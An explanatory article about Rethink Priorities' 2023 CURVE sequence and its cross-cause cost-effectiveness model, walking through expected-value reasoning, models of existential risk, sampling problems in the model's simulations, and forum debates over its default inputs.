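# Chase Carter and the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model in Rethink Priorities' 2023 CURVE Sequence

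## What was the CURVE sequence, and what part did Chase Carter and the model play in it?

"Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation" (CURVE) is a series of ten posts that the research organisation Rethink Priorities published in autumn 2023. The posts deal with cause prioritization, or how to divide money between broad areas of charity, here global health and development, animal welfare, and existential risk. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The ninth post introduced the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (CCM), software that compares projects from all these areas in a single unit. Chase Carter is one of the eight people who designed and wrote the model.

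The CURVE sequence was for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Funds were short in 2023, and money spent on malaria nets could not go to farm animals or AI safety. These projects have no obvious common measure, since some almost certainly work and help people now, while others will probably achieve nothing but would matter enormously if they succeeded.

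### Expected value and the two claims

Expected value is the usual way to put such projects on one scale. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Expected value maximization means choosing the action with the highest expected value.

For example, the fourth CURVE post describes a choice between two options. Option A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 99% chance of saving none.

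- Expected value of A: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives
- Expected value of B: 0.01 × 1,200 = 12 lives

Someone who maximizes expected value picks B, although B fails 99 times in 100, because they compare options only by the chance of success multiplied by the number of people saved. If the chance fell to 1 in 100,000 and the number rose to 1.2 million, B would still save 12 lives in expectation, and they would still pick it.

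In their introduction to the sequence, the philosophers Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck show how this feature leads to prioritizing existential risk. Far more people will live if humanity lasts another million years than if it lasts a few centuries. An action with a small chance of securing the longer future can therefore have a higher expected value than one that is nearly sure to help people alive today. By the same reasoning, helping insects and shrimps can take priority over helping humans, because there are so many of them that the expected value is high even if the probability that they are sentient is low. Fischer and Clatterbuck grant that there are strong philosophical arguments for expected value maximization. But they think conclusions like these justify looking at the alternatives, which effective altruists had discussed little.

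The sequence tests two claims:

1. We ought to set priorities by maximizing expected value.
2. Maximizing expected value supports putting existential risk above every other cause.

The practical conclusion that existential risk should come first depends on two claims, that we should maximize expected value and that doing so favours existential risk. A person might accept the first but doubt the second, which depends on how long humanity will last, how many people will live, and how much any project can change the risk. Fischer and Clatterbuck say they are sceptical of both claims. They do not defend any particular split of money between the causes.

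Readers of the introduction raised two objections that bear on how much the sequence can establish. One pointed out that expected value maximization has strong theoretical support, and asked whether its rivals have implications just as odd. The team answered that its main aim was to explore what the alternatives imply, and that it was content to motivate them without arguing for them at length. Much of CURVE is therefore conditional, describing which causes do better or worse if you are averse to risk in a certain way. Another reader said that most of the thoughtful people they knew who favoured global health did not reject expected value as a goal, but put less weight on simple expected value calculations when making decisions. That objection applies especially to the CCM, which is a large calculation of this kind.

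### The ten posts

After the introduction, the sequence has three parts, which Rethink Priorities' *The CURVE Sequence* summarises post by post. Posts two to four consider alternatives to expected value maximization. In "If contractualism, then AMF" (the Against Malaria Foundation), Fischer finds that contractualism, a moral theory on which we must be able to justify our actions to the people they affect, favours the surest global health work. Clatterbuck's post on animals of uncertain sentience compares helping very many creatures that may feel nothing with helping fewer that are almost certainly sentient, under several kinds of risk aversion. Laura Duffy then applies formal models of risk aversion to all the cause areas.

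Posts five to eight address the value of existential risk work. Arvo Muñoz Morán's "How bad would human extinction be?" extends an earlier model by Toby Ord, David Thorstad and Thomas Adamczewski, and finds that the value of preventing extinction is astronomical only under a select few assumptions about future risk and growth. "Charting the precipice" sets out the many premises behind the time of perils hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. David Rhys Bernard's "Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating" uses data from randomised trials in development economics to measure how uncertainty grows over horizons of 1 to 20 years, and therefore how much to discount long-range estimates. In the eighth post, Duffy considers only the next few generations, and finds existential risk work competitive with animal welfare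 work and probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health work.

The CCM and a post by the organisation's leadership make up the last part of the sequence. The model combines the two earlier lines of work. It calculates expected values from the assumptions a user enters about the future, and it also records how often a project fails or does harm. Someone averse to risk needs to see the whole spread of outcomes, not only the average.

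### What the model is for

The CCM is a web application. A user chooses a project, such as a campaign to get hens out of cages or a programme of AI safety research, and enters a range of possible values for each uncertain input. The software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values from those ranges and calculating the outcome each time. It reports the results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, or their equivalent, per $1,000, where one DALY is one year of healthy life lost.

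A separate module estimates the value of research that might find a better way to spend money in global health or animal welfare. It allows for the chance that a study finds nothing or that funders ignore it, and weighs the cost of the research against the benefit. Rethink Priorities built this module to help choose among its own possible research projects.

According to Rethink Priorities' overview, the CCM's main goal is to clarify how the choice of inputs translates into uncertainty about results. Derek Shiller, who wrote the overview, calls the model "an inadequate tool for definitive comparisons." He says it can influence what people believe but shouldn't decide it, and he asks users to combine its outputs with other evidence.

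The model covers only projects that are fairly easy to quantify. It cannot represent campaigns for vegetarianism, which affect animals indirectly, or attempts to improve the decisions of institutions. For some inputs, nobody knows what range is sensible, and a range chosen more or less arbitrarily can make the uncertainty seem better understood than it is. The team may also have left out an important input or connected the inputs wrongly. More simulations would not reveal such an error, and the spread of results would look narrower than it should.

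According to Shiller, the team first intended the model's default inputs to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but had trouble agreeing on the values. Shiller explained this in a discussion under Rethink Priorities' forum post on the CCM, after the commenter Vasco Grilo ran the model on its defaults and ranked the projects by cost-effectiveness. Shiller replied that people should put very little trust in the defaults, and that the team had decided to "explicitly stand back from the defaults". Another commenter, calebp, thought the team underrated how many people would adopt them anyway. Shiller called this a fair criticism and confirmed that the project had begun with a plan to provide "somewhat authoritative numbers". Where the team disagreed, it settled on middle-of-the-road choices. For example, the default time horizon is a thousand years, which another member of the team described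 as a compromise.

Shiller suggested offering several sets of defaults, each reflecting the views of a different part of the community. In a later comment, he conceded that the process of choosing the values "wasn't always principled or systematic". The CCM's rankings under its 2023 settings are therefore poor evidence of which charity deserves money, though they are good evidence of how the model behaves.

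### Carter's part

The acknowledgements in Rethink Priorities' post credit eight people with designing and writing the CCM. Besides Carter and Derek Shiller, they are Bernardo Baron, Agustín Covarrubias, Marcus Davis, Michael Dickens, Laura Duffy and Peter Wildeford. The post lists all eight alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much each person contributed. A separate line thanks Bernard, Clatterbuck, Duffy, Fischer and Muñoz Morán for conceptual guidance, and Carter is not among them. Shiller wrote the text that explains the model.

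More is known about what several of the others did. Davis and Wildeford were co-CEOs of Rethink Priorities, and the code extensively uses squigglepy, a software library by Wildeford. Duffy produced part of the animal welfare model. Dickens mentions in the comments having helped as a contractor, and Covarrubias lists a past job as a software engineer on the Worldview Investigations Team, the group at Rethink Priorities behind CURVE. Shiller has a doctorate in philosophy and, according to Rethink Priorities' *Derek Shiller*, had been lead web developer at The Humane League, an animal charity. The team held a public walkthrough of the model on 28 November 2023, and Norman and Thunberg's announcement named Shiller and Fischer as attending for the team.

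There is no comparable detail about Carter. The CCM post is the only entry under Carter's name in Rethink Priorities' *Publications*, and no post, comment or identifiable piece of code by Carter alone has been found. The post is therefore best read as giving the team's views in Shiller's words. Nothing connects Carter personally with any particular assumption or default value, or with an opinion on whether existential risk should come first.

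### How the leadership proposed to use such models

Davis and Wildeford wrote the tenth and last post, working from a draft by Fischer. They explain how Rethink Priorities would make decisions, given the doubts the earlier posts had raised. Both had also helped build the CCM, which makes their view of such models useful.

The leadership favours building more such models. They argue that putting numbers on one's uncertainty usually leads to better decisions, even when nobody can give a precise estimate, and that replacing the numbers with looser verbal judgments tends to make the difficulties worse. They say they do not take the outputs literally and that qualitative reasoning still has a place. They also name gaps that could change the result of a whole comparison. For example, returns probably diminish at different rates in different causes, and it is extremely difficult to say how much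 credit a particular effort deserves for a lower risk of nuclear war. The leadership treats a calculation as one input among several, which partly answers the reader who distrusted expected value calculations.

The larger change is that Rethink Priorities would keep calculating expected values but also evaluate its options under other decision theories, including some that are averse to risk. Davis and Wildeford reason that every known theory gives up some plausible principle or has some implausible consequence, so nobody should be very confident in any one of them. Suppose you are 70% confident in expected value maximization and think that, if it is wrong, there is a 70% chance that the right theory is a variant that treats very small probabilities as zero. Your confidence is then 70% in the standard theory, 21% in the variant and 9% in everything else. Davis and Wildeford suggest that you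 might need to be more than 90% confident in one theory, or in a group of theories that recommend the same actions, before you could safely ignore the rest.

This is a reasonable case for consulting several theories, but it leaves open how to combine their conclusions into one decision. If one theory values a project at trillions of lives and another gives it a negative value, a simple average will be dominated by the first value. Davis and Wildeford see no justification for a method that favours expected value so heavily, but they do not propose a formula of their own. They mention structured group procedures such as Delphi panels, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, but say they have not yet chosen among them. They estimate that analysing decision frameworks and the returns to spending in each cause would take several people perhaps three to six months.

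Meanwhile, their rule of thumb is to look first for options that do well under many theories. They cite Duffy's finding that corporate campaigns for chickens are never the worst choice under the theories Duffy compared. Where no such option exists, they would consider dividing resources proportionally among the different reasonable approaches. A fund that Rethink Priorities (2026) launched in May 2026 similarly splits donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. It bases its allocations on a newer cross-cause model that accounts for moral weights, attitudes to risk and the discounting of future benefits.

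## How does the model value a project that reduces existential risk?

Preventing extinction saves the people alive today and allows later generations to exist. To value a project that lowers the risk, the CCM needs estimates of how long humanity might last, how many people will live, and how much the project changes the risk. Its method resembles a simpler calculation in Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, the technical report behind the sequence's fifth post. The report uses fixed numbers where the CCM uses random draws, which makes the logic easier to follow.

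### Muñoz Morán's calculation

Each year, humanity either goes extinct, with probability r, or survives and produces some value v. Nothing after extinction has any value. To find the expected value of a world w, multiply each year's value by the chance of surviving that long, and add up the results:

E(w) = (1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

The unit is one year of the world as it was in 2023, with about 8 billion people enjoying 0.85 quality-adjusted life years each. A project M cuts the yearly risk by some fraction f for a number of years, which is the project's persistence. If w′ is the world with the project, the project's value is the difference between the two sums:

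E(M) = E(w′) − E(w)

In one example, the risk of extinction is 0.2229% a year for a century, or 20% over the whole century, and 0.01% a year after that. The universe ends after 10,000 years, and each year humanity survives before then is worth 1. Without any project, the future has an expected value of about 5,116.5 years. A project that halves the risk for five years raises this to about 5,145.2, so it is worth roughly 28.6 years of the present world. This matches a simpler estimate, in which the project removes half of the roughly 1.1% risk over those five years, and 0.56% of 5,100 years is about 28.6.

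Earlier work by Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski had used a model of this kind to argue that pessimism about extinction does not strengthen the case for preventing it, and can weaken it. The simplest version, where the yearly risk r and the value of each year never change, shows why. If humanity survives this year, it can expect 1/r years of value, counting this one. Cutting this year's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the expected gain is f × r × 1/r = f years of value. When the risk is higher, the project removes more of it but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel. A relative cut of 0.01% for one year is therefore worth one ten-thousandth of a year of the present world, or about 53 minutes. That is about 680,000 quality-adjusted life years, which is large but far from astronomical.

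### Twenty possible futures

Muñoz Morán combines five patterns of growth with four patterns of risk. Yearly value can stay constant, or grow in proportion to time, its square or its cube. It can also follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a cap. Cubic growth represents expansion into space. Risk can stay constant, drop after one dangerous period (the "time of perils" case), drop and then return in a second dangerous period (the "two great filters" case), or fall exponentially towards a floor.

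The table gives the value of cutting the yearly risk by 0.01% of itself for five years, in years of the present world.

| Risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decay | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

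The largest value is about 100 million times the smallest, although the project is the same in every cell. A second great filter makes little difference, lowering the value by about a fifth. Growth matters far more. In the time of perils, cubic growth makes the project about 6 million times as valuable as constant value does. (Muñoz Morán's text says 11 million, which does not match the figures in the report's own table.)

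The review *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* concludes that only cubic and logistic growth give astronomical value to reducing existential risk. Cubic growth does so only if it can continue through a long period of safety. If risk stays constant, the project is worth only about as much as four months of the present world, because humanity probably goes extinct before much growth occurs. Logistic growth depends less on safety, since most of the increase comes early.

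A project's value also depends on how long its effect lasts, though the gains diminish. In the time of perils scenario with cubic growth, extending the effect from 5 years to 50 multiplies the project's value by ten, but extending it from 50 to 500 multiplies it by only 2.4. Muñoz Morán doubts that many projects will last longer than 50 years. For example, a law limiting the computing power available for AI might not survive the next election. Someone else might also have done the same thing a few years later, which makes it unclear how many years of protection to credit to the first project.

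All 20 values are finite even if the universe lasts forever, because the yearly risk never falls to zero. A commenter on the forum version of Rethink Priorities' report objected that the minimum risk was too high. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³, so the model practically rules out a very long-lived civilization. Muñoz Morán agreed that risk is unlikely to stay constant for so long, but had no strong intuition about how low it would go. Another commenter cited the researcher Carl Shulman's guess of one in a million per century, which is about 10,000 times lower than Muñoz Morán's minimum.

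Under cubic growth, the result depends heavily on the assumed long-run risk. For a small constant yearly risk r, Muñoz Morán's formula values the future at roughly 6/r⁴, so dividing the risk by ten makes the future 10,000 times as valuable. Nobody has data that could settle whether the long-run risk is 1 in 10,000 a year or 1 in 100,000.

### Why Bernard doubts the time of perils

Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, asks what would have to be true for risk to fall and stay low. The post examines a strong version of the time of perils, in which aligned AI (AI that reliably acts on human goals) ends the danger. The case for putting existential risk first then needs four claims:

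- Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it.
- Aligned AI will bring it down to a very low level and keep it there.
- The future that follows will be long, large and good.
- Morality gives overwhelming weight to bringing that future about.

Bernard breaks these into 18 premises, each open to doubt. Aligned AI would have to deal with every other serious threat, including supervolcanoes and wars between great powers, but it might make wars harder to prevent by speeding up arms races. It would have to stay aligned indefinitely and out of the hands of people who would misuse it. There would also have to be no unknown dangers ahead. People would have to want a vast future, and they might agree on preventing extinction but disagree about settling space. Even a vast future might be bad if it contained enough suffering animals or digital minds.

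In the full post, Rethink Priorities gives no probabilities for the premises but considers it reasonable to have low credence in the whole case. Someone who relied on this version alone would have to be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%. Even if 18 independent premises each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be under 2%. But the premises are not independent, since an AI able to stop pandemics would probably also be better at stopping hostile AI. Bernard also says some of the premises may be unnecessary.

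Bernard acknowledges that even a 10% chance that the case is right could give existential risk work a much higher expected value than other causes. The doubts therefore matter most to people who are unwilling to base their decisions on small probabilities.

### How the CCM simulates a project

The 2023 version of the CCM draws 150,000 random values for each input instead of using Muñoz Morán's fixed inputs. The draws are independent, so a high value for one input does not make a high value for another more likely.

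The software then randomly selects whether the project has any effect and, if so, whether it helps or backfires. If the chance of no effect is 30%, the CCM gives 30% of the samples a value of zero and leaves the others unchanged. A simpler model would cut every result by 30%, which gives the same average but doesn't show how often the project achieves nothing.

The user divides the future into a series of risk eras, each with a length and a fixed yearly chance of extinction. A user who believes in the time of perils can enter a dangerous century followed by a long, safe era. The model calculates how long humanity lasts with the project and without it. A successful project directly lowers the yearly risk by some proportion for only a few decades, but if humanity survives that period because of the project, the model credits it with the years of life that follow.

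Most samples show no benefit even when the project works as intended. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. In 98 of 100 possible histories, the disaster would not have happened even without the project. In one, it happens despite the project. In the last, the project prevents it, and only that history has a value above zero. Shiller confirmed in the comments on Rethink Priorities' post that "zero effect" means no disaster was averted, even if the probability changed.

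The model also counts catastrophes that kill many people without causing extinction. According to Shiller, on the default settings and over the next thousand years, much of the benefit of work on natural disasters and engineered pandemics comes from preventing relatively small disasters. So someone who cares little about the far future could still have a reason to fund such work.

### Why speed and survival time matter most

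By default, the model stops counting in the year 3023, and the Earth's capacity limits the population until then. Users can move the cutoff as far into the future as they like. With a later cutoff, humanity eventually spreads beyond the solar system at the same constant speed in every direction. The user chooses this speed, the density of habitable star systems, and the number of people in each.

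The consequences follow from the volume of a sphere. If settlement starts at time zero and spreads at speed s, then after t years it fills a sphere of radius s × t. With d habitable systems per unit of volume and p people per system, the population is:

N(t) = (4/3)π × d × p × s³ × t³

To get the total number of years lived before extinction at time T, add up the population over every year until then:

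Total life-years = (π/3) × d × p × s³ × T⁴

Doubling the number of people per system doubles the total. Doubling the speed multiplies it by 8, and doubling the survival time multiplies it by 16. If plausible speeds span a factor of ten, the total varies by a factor of 1,000, and the same range for survival time gives a factor of 10,000. This is why Rethink Priorities found that these two inputs affect the value of existential risk work most, while the value of an individual life makes little difference.

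The same formula explains Muñoz Morán's 6/r⁴. Under a constant yearly risk, humanity's average survival time is about 1/r, and life-years grow with the fourth power of survival time.

Nobody can measure the speed of interstellar travel or how long civilization will survive. Nobody knows how feasible it will be to settle other star systems, or what might threaten a civilization that has already lasted a thousand years. With the 3023 cutoff, the population cannot grow beyond what the Earth can support, so the fourth-power growth does not occur. Moving the cutoff later therefore changes the calculation from one about people on Earth to one about the speed of interstellar travel.

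### Comparing the result with other causes

To compare causes, the CCM converts the difference in years of human life into DALYs per $1,000. The model assumes that future people will have the same level of welfare as people today, which Shiller thought was probably pessimistic. Shiller said the team preferred DALYs per $1,000 to the more familiar cost per DALY because the cost per DALY is infinite when a project has no effect, which happens in a great many samples.

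The other causes need much less modelling. For global health, the team took published estimates from sources such as the charity evaluator GiveWell and added uncertainty ranges. For farmed animals, the model multiplies the improvement in each animal's welfare by the number of animals affected and divides by the cost. It then adjusts for the probability that the species is sentient and for how much welfare its members can experience, using defaults from Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project.

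As one commenter pointed out, this makes the comparison uneven. Existential risk projects get credit for benefits over a thousand years or more, while a malaria or chicken welfare charity gets none for its effects on later generations. Shiller replied that the team had tried to capture the value people usually attribute to each cause, and that modelling side effects would make the results depend heavily on which ones the team chose. That is a fair practical reason, but it means a longer time horizon can help only existential risk projects, not the other two causes.

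### What the CCM takes from the earlier posts

The CCM uses three of Muñoz Morán's main ideas: eras of constant risk, cubic growth once humanity settles space, and projects whose effects wear off. It also covers some of what Muñoz Morán left for future research, including Monte Carlo simulation and catastrophes short of extinction. Muñoz Morán's report considers only projects that reduce risk or have no effect, although its formula also allows for projects that increase risk. The CCM includes that possibility as a standard input.

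The model leaves out other ideas from the two reports. It does not include logistic growth, and a user can only approximate a smooth decline in risk with a series of shorter eras. Most of Bernard's 18 premises have no input of their own. A user who doubts them can enter higher risks for later eras, but cannot represent a long future full of suffering, because the model gives every future life the same positive value.

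The model also cannot represent a project that lowers risk now but raises it later, which Shiller said might be true of a pause in AI development. It also leaves out what Shiller called trajectory changes, which make the future better or worse without affecting whether humanity survives. He suggested that someone who expects aligned superintelligence within a century could set very low risks after that date and treat a project as slightly raising the chance of reaching it. This reintroduces the time of perils as the user's assumption, which the model does not test.

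### The AI Misalignment Megaproject

The CCM's built-in examples include the "AI Misalignment Megaproject", an imaginary effort to prevent AI from pursuing goals that conflict with ours. In 2023, the project had a default budget of $8–28 billion and a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it did have an effect, there was a 70% chance that the effect was good. A harmful effect raised the risk by about 30% as much as a good one lowered it.

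- **Chance of helping:** 2.7% × 70% = 1.89%
- **Chance of backfiring:** 2.7% × 30% = 0.81%
- **Expected reduction in risk:** 1.89% − (0.81% × 0.3) ≈ 1.65% of the reduction from a success

The high chance of failure reflects the team's doubts about what money alone can achieve. Shiller argued that the technical problem might be too hard for any budget to solve, or so easy that others would solve it anyway. Even if its difficulty lay between those extremes, getting governments and companies to adopt the solution would be extremely difficult.

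The possibility of backfire reduces the expected benefit only modestly, from 1.89% to 1.65% of the benefit of a success, because the model's default settings make backfires both rarer and smaller than successes. If a backfire did as much harm as a success did good, the expected benefit would be 1.08%, and it would fall to zero if the harm were about 2.3 times as large as the good.

To turn this into DALYs, we need to know how much a success would reduce the risk and how many years of life are at stake. Suppose, for illustration, that a success lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that extinction would take 500 years of life from each of 8 billion people, or 4 trillion years in total. A certain success would then save 40 billion years in expectation. Given the megaproject's chances, the expected saving is about 660 million years. On a budget of $18 billion, that is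 about 37 DALYs averted per $1,000. If settling space made the future a million times larger, the project would avert 37 million DALYs per $1,000 in expectation, but it would still have a 97.3% chance of doing nothing.

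## Does existential risk work come out ahead in expected value?

Using inputs the team found plausible, Rethink Priorities found that existential risk projects had a higher expected value than projects in the other two causes over a long enough future. The possibility of settling space quickly is enough to produce this result, because it makes the potential number of future people so large that existential risk work has the higher expected value almost regardless of how unlikely fast settlement is.

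Someone using the web application in 2023 might not have seen this, because with a long future and the standard 150,000 samples, a project's average could be positive on one run and negative on the next with the same inputs. The average stabilized only when the team drew billions of samples.

### Why 150,000 samples are too few

Dan Keys, a commenter on the forum post, suggested an explanation. An existential risk project might have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, so it would do so in an average of 1.5 samples in a run of 150,000. A run would have a 22% chance of containing no such sample, a 33% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. The model's estimates of the future's length and size affect the result only through these few samples, because they are multiplied by zero in all the others.

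A run with no such sample includes no value from the far future. This seems to have happened to another commenter, OscarD, who tested a small project on biological risks. OscarD extended the future to 100 million years, raised the speed of settlement to 90% of the speed of light, and cut the yearly risk of extinction in a late era to 1 in 100 million. OscarD reported under Rethink Priorities' post that the result never rose much above 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. After a reply from the team, OscarD concluded that the project had prevented some smaller catastrophes in these runs but no extinctions. The changes to the far future therefore could not affect the result.

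In a run with a few such samples, a single one can determine the result. Once humanity settles space, the number of life-years grows with the fourth power of survival time, so a sample in which humanity could last six times as long as in another counts for about 1,300 times as much. If the project backfires in that sample, the average for the whole run is negative. Shiller explained that when the variance is high enough, the average takes the sign of its most extreme value. If a project backfires in a quarter of the cases where it matters, about a quarter of runs will have a negative average. The sign of a single run's average is therefore very weak evidence about the project.

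Keys proposed splitting the calculation in two. In a simple case where only extinction matters, and a backfire costs as much as a success gains, it would be:

Expected value = (chance of preventing extinction − chance of causing it) × average value of survival

Suppose the project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference, and three-quarters of the differences are good. The first factor is then 0.5 in 100,000. This needs no simulation, so all 150,000 samples can be used to estimate the second factor, the value of survival. A few very long futures would still make that estimate noisy, but survival has a positive value in every sample, so the sign of the result would stop flipping. The shortcut works only if the value of survival is unrelated to whether the project backfires, as the CCM assumes.

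Shiller said the team had chosen simulation because it placed fewer limits on how the model could develop, and that they were now adding more direct methods where possible. Dickens had considered calculating the results directly while working on the CCM, but the team lacked the capacity to do it well. He later wrote such methods in his spare time but did not try to run the CCM on them. Another member of the team promised an update that would let users draw billions of samples. That would remove sampling error, but the average could still be wrong if the inputs were wrong.

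### Two default runs with opposite rankings

Two users published lists of results from the model's default settings, measured in DALYs averted, or their equivalent, per $1,000. Vasco Grilo posted one list under Rethink Priorities' post, and Mo Putera recorded the other in personal notes on the new tool.

| Project | Grilo | Putera |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cash transfers | 2 | 1.7 |
| Good global health project | 39 | 39 |
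| Generic carp project | 37 | 36 |
| Generic black soldier fly project | 46 | 5.6 |
| Generic chicken campaign | 714 | 719 |
| Portfolio of biorisk projects | 5,919 | 132 |
| Nanotech Safety Megaproject | 3,199 | 73 |
| AI Misalignment Megaproject | 1,611 | 154 |

Grilo's figure for cage-free campaigns was also 714. The AI megaproject is more than twice as cost-effective as those campaigns in Grilo's list, but only about a fifth as cost-effective in Putera's. The results for health and chickens barely differ between the lists, so the reversal comes entirely from the existential risk estimates.

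Sampling error could account for the biorisk and nanotech results. If preventing extinction preserves a population of 10 billion for the thousand years up to the default cutoff, it saves 10 trillion years of life. The biorisk portfolio costs $15–30 million. At the middle of that range, one prevented extinction among 150,000 samples raises the average by about 3,000 DALYs per $1,000. Two such samples would produce about Grilo's 5,919, and smaller catastrophes might produce Putera's 132 if no sample prevented an extinction. For the nanotech project, which costs $10–30 million, one prevented extinction adds about 3,300, close to Grilo's 3,199. Grilo warned that the existential risk results changed from run to run but thought they had the right order of magnitude, which is doubtful for these two projects.

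The AI megaproject is different because it costs about a thousand times as much, so each prevented extinction raises its average by only about 3.7. An average of 1,611 therefore requires about 435 more extinctions prevented than caused, while an average of 154 requires about 42. Chance might shift that difference by a few dozen, but not by nearly 400. If both users drew 150,000 samples, the model must have had different settings in the two runs.

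Either a horizon ten times as long or a larger assumed effect on risk would produce a gap of this size, and the second seems more likely. Nuño Sempere, commenting under Grilo's list, calculated that the megaproject lowered existential risk by about 0.6% overall. If he meant percentage points, at least 0.6% of samples should have shown a benefit, but in Putera's run fewer than 0.4% showed any effect, good or bad. The chances of failure and backfire were the same both times. The reported budget was $8–20 billion in Sempere's comment and $8–28 billion in Putera's notes, which is too small a difference to explain a tenfold gap. A team member had written that some of the built-in projects would probably change soon, so Putera may have used a later version with a smaller effect on risk, but it is unclear which input changed.

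The averages in Putera's run also depended heavily on rare outcomes. Excluding the most extreme 0.1% of samples lowered the AI megaproject's average from 154 to 27, and excluding the most extreme 1% lowered it to zero. Rare outcomes also mattered outside existential risk work. A generic shrimp project averaged 7.8, although 81% of samples showed no effect and 95% fell below 8.0. At least 85% of its expected value therefore came from the top 5% of samples. The team had not expected rare outcomes to matter so much for the less speculative projects.

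The best animal welfare projects rank above the leading global health projects in both lists. Rethink Priorities concluded that their expected value was much higher, though somewhat more uncertain. The chicken campaigns score about 18 times as high as the good health project. Shiller thought the health figures were accurate only to roughly an order of magnitude, but even a tenfold error in the health figure would not reverse the ranking. The ranking depends on the model's estimates of how much chickens can suffer, and Shiller agreed with Grilo that the result was unsurprising given those estimates.

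### What if only the next few generations count?

Duffy's post on the next few generations counts only the benefits of existential risk work to people living in the next 120 to 180 years, which avoids the question of space settlement. It assumes a population and quality of life similar to today's or slightly higher. Duffy wanted to test a common argument that existential risk should be a top priority even for people who give no weight to the distant future.

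Duffy modeled twelve scenarios for a project costing $100 million. They differ in the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that any effect is good, the relative size of a backfire, and how much a success lowers the risk. This reduction is measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per $1 billion. The table shows six scenarios beside two charities, with cage-free campaigns valued in two ways.

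| Project | Expected reduction in risk (basis points per $1 billion) | DALYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight on hens | – | 73 |
| Scenario 3 | 0.8 | 88 |
| Scenario 5 | 1.5 | 200 |
| Scenario 7 | 7.2 | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' weights | – | 1,132 |
| Scenario 12 | 55 | 6,320 |
| Scenario 11 | 567 | 67,125 |

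Existential risk work is more than ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets if it reduces the risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Over 150 years, a population of 8 billion lives 1.2 trillion years in total, and 1.5 basis points (0.015%) of that is 180 million years. At $1 billion, that is 180 years of life per $1,000, compared with 19 for the nets.

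Cage-free campaigns are harder to beat. With Rethink Priorities' estimates of hens' capacity for welfare, they do better than all nine scenarios that Duffy considered possible, but worse than the three that Duffy called implausible. Only scenario 11, which assumes an 81% chance of lowering the risk by 5 to 10 percentage points per $1 billion, beats them by more than a factor of ten. With much lower weights on hens, most of the scenarios beat the campaigns, though those that cut risk by up to 3.5 basis points are still within a factor of ten of the campaigns.

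These results undermine the claim that existential risk work is overwhelmingly better even on a short horizon. But Duffy chose the risk reductions to cover a range of opinion, and nobody has measured what $1 billion would achieve. Funders can therefore use the report to see how effective a project would need to be, which is more useful than a ranking from unexplained defaults.

### Disputes over money and the size of the future

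Sempere thought the CCM's defaults were too pessimistic because they gave a budget of more than $8 billion only about a 3% chance of success, and he expected that someone could do better. Shiller defended the low figure, arguing that money alone was unlikely to solve alignment or get a solution adopted. But he conceded that the model should perhaps assign a higher chance of having an impact and a lower chance that the impact is good, since "a few billion dollars is likely to shake things up".

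Those two changes would partly offset each other. Suppose the chance of any effect doubles to 5.4%, while the share of good effects falls from 70% to 55%. If a backfire still does 30% as much harm as a success does good, the expected benefit rises by only about a third, from 1.65% to 2.24% of the value of a success.

The assumed effect on risk matters much more. Sempere estimated a reduction of 0.6 percentage points for $8–20 billion, which is 3 to 7.5 basis points per $1 billion and well above Duffy's threshold. Putera pointed out that Sempere had left out backfires, but with the model's defaults, including them would lower the estimate by only about an eighth. Putera's own run implies a reduction of roughly 0.03 percentage points, or about 0.15 basis points per $1 billion. At that level, the megaproject would be no better than malaria nets over the next few generations.

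Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the CCM greatly undervalued the far future. In a comment on Rethink Priorities' post, he estimated the value of surviving the present dangers at the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy lives, because advanced technology could eventually turn the resources of many star systems into something valuable. He feared that the model would undervalue long-term projects by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Another commenter, calebp, also found the default settings for existential risk too conservative, and had trouble entering populations large enough to represent digital people.

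Shiller agreed that the model underestimated the expected value of the far future, and guessed that the true figure was infinite, if it was defined at all. He also thought the model was more flexible than Stein-Perlman suggested. Users can move the cutoff far past 3023 and choose settlement near the speed of light, with a quintillion minds around each star. Larger populations would raise the already enormous returns, but they would not change the chance that a project fails or backfires. Shiller therefore thought that whether existential risk work was the obvious choice depended on how people felt about the risk of failing or backfiring, not on the exact size of the future.

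Grilo questioned whether anyone could be confident in a number like 10⁷⁰ lives. With about 10 billion people living 100 years each, reaching it would require an extinction risk of around 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. Stein-Perlman replied that he expected a much larger population and a long-term risk of basically zero, and that most of the value lay in such futures even if they were unlikely.

This argument depends on how fast the probability of a future falls as its value rises. Grilo gave the example of a Pareto distribution in which a future ten times as valuable is a tenth as likely. Each order of magnitude then contributes equally to the expected value, so the largest futures don't dominate it. If every order of magnitude is equally likely up to some maximum, nearly all the expected value comes from futures close to that maximum, and Grilo noted that the choice of maximum is hard to defend. Stein-Perlman's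 conclusion depends on something like the second distribution, and there is almost no evidence for choosing between the two.

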